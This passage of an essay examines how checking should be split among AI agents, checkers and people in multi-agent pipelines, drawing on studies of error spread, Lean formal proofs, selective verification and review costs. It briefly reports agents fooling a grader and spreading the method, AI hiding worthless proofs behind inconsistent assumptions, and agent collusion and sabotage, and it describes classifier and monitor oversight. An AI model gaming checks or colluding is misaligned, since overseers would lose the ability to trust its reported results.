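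The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, teams whose agents worked separately failed 63.0%, teams with a coordinator failed 53.7%, and teams whose agents debated one another without a coordinator failed 52.3%. On average, then, checking by a coordinator or through debate made up for the damage done by splitting the work, but these teams took more than three and a half times as many turns as a single agent to do about as well. The estimated growth in errors had no significant effect on success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams.

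The average combines very different results across tasks. A coordinated team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, a coordinated team lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%.

A coordinator was also better at catching some errors than others. The rate at which agents omitted necessary context was 24.1% in teams whose agents worked separately and 8.3% in teams with a coordinator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%, but errors that built up in calculations fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. Someone who sees everybody's work can notice a gap or a contradiction, but a wrong number may agree with everything calculated from it, as it did in the Boeing report.

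How far an error spreads also depends on how many agents receive it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of team running on three Qwen models. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent received the error, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one did. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes teams that similarly filter out isolated mistakes but can settle on a false consensus when agents keep reusing one another's text.

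Yu and colleagues also compared giving source material to the agents at the start, to all the agents, and to the one agent their method picked as most in need of it. For all three models, supplying the one picked agent gave more accurate answers than supplying the agents at the start, and used less text. For the two newer models, it was also about as accurate as supplying every agent, at 55% to 60% of the cost. Singh and Pawar's advice to start with the first handoff may therefore suit a simple chain that begins with a wrong number better than other teams.

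## How should checking be divided in a pipeline of AI agents, and what is left for people?

The agent that produces a piece of work should attach whatever makes it easy to check, and the agent that receives it should run a quick automatic check before using it. A separate checker with access to the original documents should examine what no program can test, and a named person should be responsible for the pipeline's final output. Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement but apparently not the whole.

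### A job for each role

Suppose one agent takes figures from a company's accounts, another analyses them and a third writes a report. The agent that reads the accounts should pass on each figure with its page number and the exact words around it. This takes little extra work, because it already has the accounts open, while a later agent would have to search for the figure again. But the attached passage may not support the figure. A source can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as it did for some of the dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

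Agents can also pass a check without doing the work. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the method spread through the group in 27 minutes.

Before the analyst uses a figure, an ordinary program can confirm that the quoted passage is in the accounts and contains that figure. This is the best time to check, because a wrong figure is soon used in growth rates and explanations, as happened in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. The program will miss a figure that the agent copied correctly from the wrong year. If its rules are faulty, it will also block correct work, which happened often in Elina's trials.

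The separate checker decides whether the accounts support the report's conclusions and whether it leaves out anything important. The checker needs the accounts because AI models without the source tend to miss the same errors. This check takes more resources than the program's, and it fails if the accounts are wrong and the checker trusts them too.

A person has to answer for the result because fines and suspensions do not work on an agent. That person needs the power to hold back a report and change how the pipeline works. The arrangement fails if they approve everything without checking it.

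A company can also use fewer agents, which leaves fewer handoffs to check. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that people often use several agents for work that a single agent would do better.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A producer can do the most for its recipients in mathematics, where an agent can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Checking a long proof by hand is slow. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to fix.

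In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that building and checking all of it takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores. Anyone with a large enough computer can therefore check the proof without understanding the mathematics or trusting Claude.

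The agents worked on Prove2Me, which its developers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) describe as a platform that arranges a project as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could prove a statement by assuming the smaller ones beneath it, which other agents then had to prove.

Lean should never accept a proof of a false statement, but agents could waste days attempting one. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, an agent approved a false statement because it had argued that the statement held in a particular case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before any work was wasted.

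Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved that evening, but it had checked each statement separately. Two statements could each pass such a check by assuming the other, and together they would prove nothing. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems as a single project outside the platform. It then ran two outside checking tools, one of which is an independent version of Lean's core program. Agents that write reports can also cite one another in a circle, so a pipeline needs a check on the finished product even if every handoff is checked.

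Writing a proof in Lean can also expose errors that human readers missed. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, turning about 15,000 pages of published arguments into 43.1 million lines of Lean.

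Most of the problems found in the published work were minor, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom's proof uses a different approach.

### What the reader of a proof still has to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a reader still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, if the author assumes that some number is both positive and negative, Lean will accept a proof of anything, because anything follows from a contradiction. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's online chat, warned that AI could use inconsistent assumptions to make a worthless proof look convincing, though he said such tricks had been rare.

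An author can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Rute thinks that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes automatic tests that restrict which axioms each of a project's 56 declarations may use. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check, because it is one line long and a comparison tool confirmed that it matches a standard version. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder, because a reader has to check that the Lean definitions describe the right groups, including sixteen infinite families of Lie type and the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no family.

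Axiom makes this easier in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, which presents a map of the proof and a list of errata alongside the code. The company has also translated the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* explains that tags link every Lean declaration to the original text, so a mathematician can compare the two.

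Some theorems in the Fermat proof are named after well-known results by Ribet, Mazur and others but cover only the cases used in the proof. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. An agent that relied on the name alone would make the same mistake as a lawyer who cites a real case for a point the court did not decide.

The proof also does little to help someone understand why the theorem is true. The team removed the agents' comments before publishing it because the comments mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Anthropic itself does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation people can follow.

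Most office work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A program can compare a quotation with its source or repeat a calculation, but it cannot confirm that a company's costs rose because of supply problems. A checker has to judge such claims, and a company that cannot afford to check them all has to choose which ones to check.

### Choosing which work to check

When several agents answer the same question, an obvious choice is to check the cases where they disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show when this works. In the model, nine agents vote yes or no, and the majority decides. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time. But in 10% of cases, a shared failure such as a flawed source affects all nine, and each is then wrong 80% of the time. A verifier that errs 2% of the time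 can replace the majority's answer with its own.

Without any checks, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases. Checking only the cases decided 5–4 or 6–3, about a quarter of the total, reduces this to 7.93%. Checking the same number of cases at random reduces it to 9.06%.

The order reverses if each agent is wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure. Checking close votes then leaves 9.98% of answers wrong, while random checks leave 9.41%. Working through the model shows how often the majority is wrong at each level of agreement:

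| Vote | Majority wrong if a shared failure misleads each agent 80% of the time | Majority wrong if it misleads each agent 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the more severe version, almost a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong. Nine agents that are each right 80% of the time are all right in only 13% of ordinary cases, but they are all wrong in 39% of shared failures. Checking the unanimous votes first, because here they are the most likely to be wrong, cuts the overall error rate to 6.73% for the same number of checks.

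The verifier also has to be free of the failure the agents share. In the milder version, if the verifier is always wrong when that failure occurs, checking every case leaves 11.80% of answers wrong, slightly worse than not checking. A verifier that reads the same flawed source as the agents may therefore add work without catching errors.

The error rate also depends on how the agents report their votes. If three group leaders each pass on only their group's majority verdict, 12.42% of the unchecked answers are wrong instead of 11.57%. Passing on the number of votes avoids this increase.

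The votes in this model are artificial, and a real company would not know the error rates in advance. Krishnamaneni suggests estimating them by checking a sample of cases at every level of agreement. Companies should also record where each agent got its evidence, so they can tell when nine matching answers all depend on one document.

### What human review costs

People's time is usually the most expensive part of checking. Suppose a company's pipeline writes 1,000 reports, 50 of which contain one error each. An automatic gate catches 75% of the errors and costs almost nothing. A human reviewer charges $30 per report and catches 80% of the errors in it, including those the gate missed. The company can rank the reports by risk, and the riskiest tenth contains 60% of the errors that get past the gate.

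| Arrangement | Errors left | Cost of human review |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything, with no gate | 10 | $30,000 |
| Gate only | 12.5 | $0 |
| Gate, then people review a random tenth | 11.5 | $3,000 |
| Gate, then people review the riskiest tenth | 6.5 | $3,000 |
| Gate, then people review everything | 2.5 | $30,000 |

The gate plus human review of the riskiest tenth of reports leaves fewer errors than human review of everything, at about a tenth of the cost. Reviewers catch six errors in that tenth, at $500 each, whereas in a random tenth they would catch one, at $3,000. Reviewing the other 900 reports would cost another $27,000 and catch four more errors, at $6,750 each. That is worthwhile if an error could lead to a patient getting the wrong dose, but probably not if it would only embarrass the company.

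The result depends on how well the company can rank its reports by risk. This arrangement beats human review without a gate only if the riskiest tenth of reports contains more than a quarter of the remaining errors. The result also depends on people catching the errors the gate missed. If they catch only 40% of those errors, because errors that get past a program are also harder for people to catch, 9.5 errors remain.

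A company could test its ranking by reviewing some of the reports it ranked as low-risk, but one batch would reveal very little. The 900 reports outside the riskiest tenth contain about five errors, so a random sample of 100 would contain about half an error on average. The company would have to combine results from many batches or plant errors in some reports. As in the audit risk model, good automatic checks let people do less checking only if somebody has tested them.

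### A thousand agents and one theorem

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model had reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They wrote a third as much text as the earlier team, and their proof was one-seventh as long. One agent assigned work to the other 999. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, then submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them.

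People had set the task and the limits beforehand. They gave the agents 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Each agent worked in a closed environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

The grader checked whether a proof was correct, while the classifier and monitor checked how the agents behaved. A pipeline needs both kinds of check, because an agent could reach a correct result by doing something its owner would not allow. People could not have approved every action, because if all 1,000 agents worked throughout, they did 28,700 hours of work in little more than a day.

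The comparison with the earlier run is not entirely fair, since the new team started with milestones and lemmas that the old one had to work out. The agents needed so little supervision partly because Lean rejects bad proofs. No such grader exists for market reports, so the experiment is weak evidence that 1,000 agents could write sound ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in other settings where groups of Claude agents did worse, showing coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

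### When the agents belong to different firms

A company can also build a pipeline from agents that other firms run. AI makes these agents easier to connect, but Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that responsibility does not always move with the work. They distinguish the interface boundary, where users start tasks and software routes them, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit.

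In their theory, a company can safely hand a task to another firm's agent if the output takes little effort to verify and that firm can take responsibility for it, for example through a guarantee or insurance. Extracting data from documents often meets both conditions. An audit opinion meets neither, because it takes a lot of effort to verify and the auditor remains responsible whoever did the work, so the audit firm should keep control of the evidence and the review. Legal work can fall in between, with an outside agent producing drafts while the law firm controls what it files.

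Hydari and Muzaffar warn against signing for work when somebody else controls the evidence. An outside agent that coordinates the others may hold the only record of which tools it used, what they returned and how it dealt with exceptions. In that case, the company that signs cannot justify or recheck the result. Because such agents may take different steps each time, the record has to cover those steps as well as the answer.

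Companies can also lose track of their own rules, a problem that Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt. An employee might use a prompt to tell an agent when to refer an insurance claim to a manager. That instruction may have no owner, version history or tests, and it may stop matching the company's policy without anyone noticing.

Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate the theory with examples but have not tested it on data. The German ruling against Aesthetify fits the theory, because the company was liable for its chatbot's false answers even though an outside firm had trained the chatbot. A contract can settle which firm reimburses the other, but an injured customer will usually pursue the firm they dealt with. That firm should therefore require its suppliers to deliver sources and logs with their work.

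### Signing for more than anyone can read

A person who signs off on more than they can read may be accountable in name only. At 1,000 lines an hour, reading the 13 million lines of the first Fermat proof would take more than six years of full-time work. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 1,000 reports would take 250 hours. If the person who signs had no real chance of finding an error, punishing them does little to prevent the next error and mainly gives the company somebody to blame.

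One response is to accept only what people can understand. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, requires contributors to understand everything an AI wrote for them, and the Linux kernel has a similar rule on reviewing AI-generated code. Nobody could honestly claim to understand the whole Fermat proof. In an assessment published by Anthropic, Claude concluded that the proof would also break most of Mathlib's automatic formatting rules. Mathlib's requirement ensures that contributors can vouch for their work, but it excludes much of what AI can now produce.

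Another response is to have the person certify the checking process rather than each output. Chief executives, who do not recalculate every invoice, already certify that they have recently evaluated their company's controls. The person responsible for a pipeline could certify that they set its requirements, that recent tests with planted errors measured what share of them each gate catches, and that someone reviewed the riskiest work. An inspector could verify all of this from records, but would find it hard to disprove a claim to have read 1,000 reports.

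This kind of sign-off is strong for the Fermat proof, because the statement is short and the checking program is very reliable. It is weaker for the 1,000 reports. Six or seven of them probably still contain an error after the gate and the review of the riskiest tenth, and an honest signer would have to say so. A client buying market research might accept that at the right price, but the Sixth Circuit requires lawyers to read every case they cite. A law firm in that circuit therefore can't let its agents write more than its lawyers can check.
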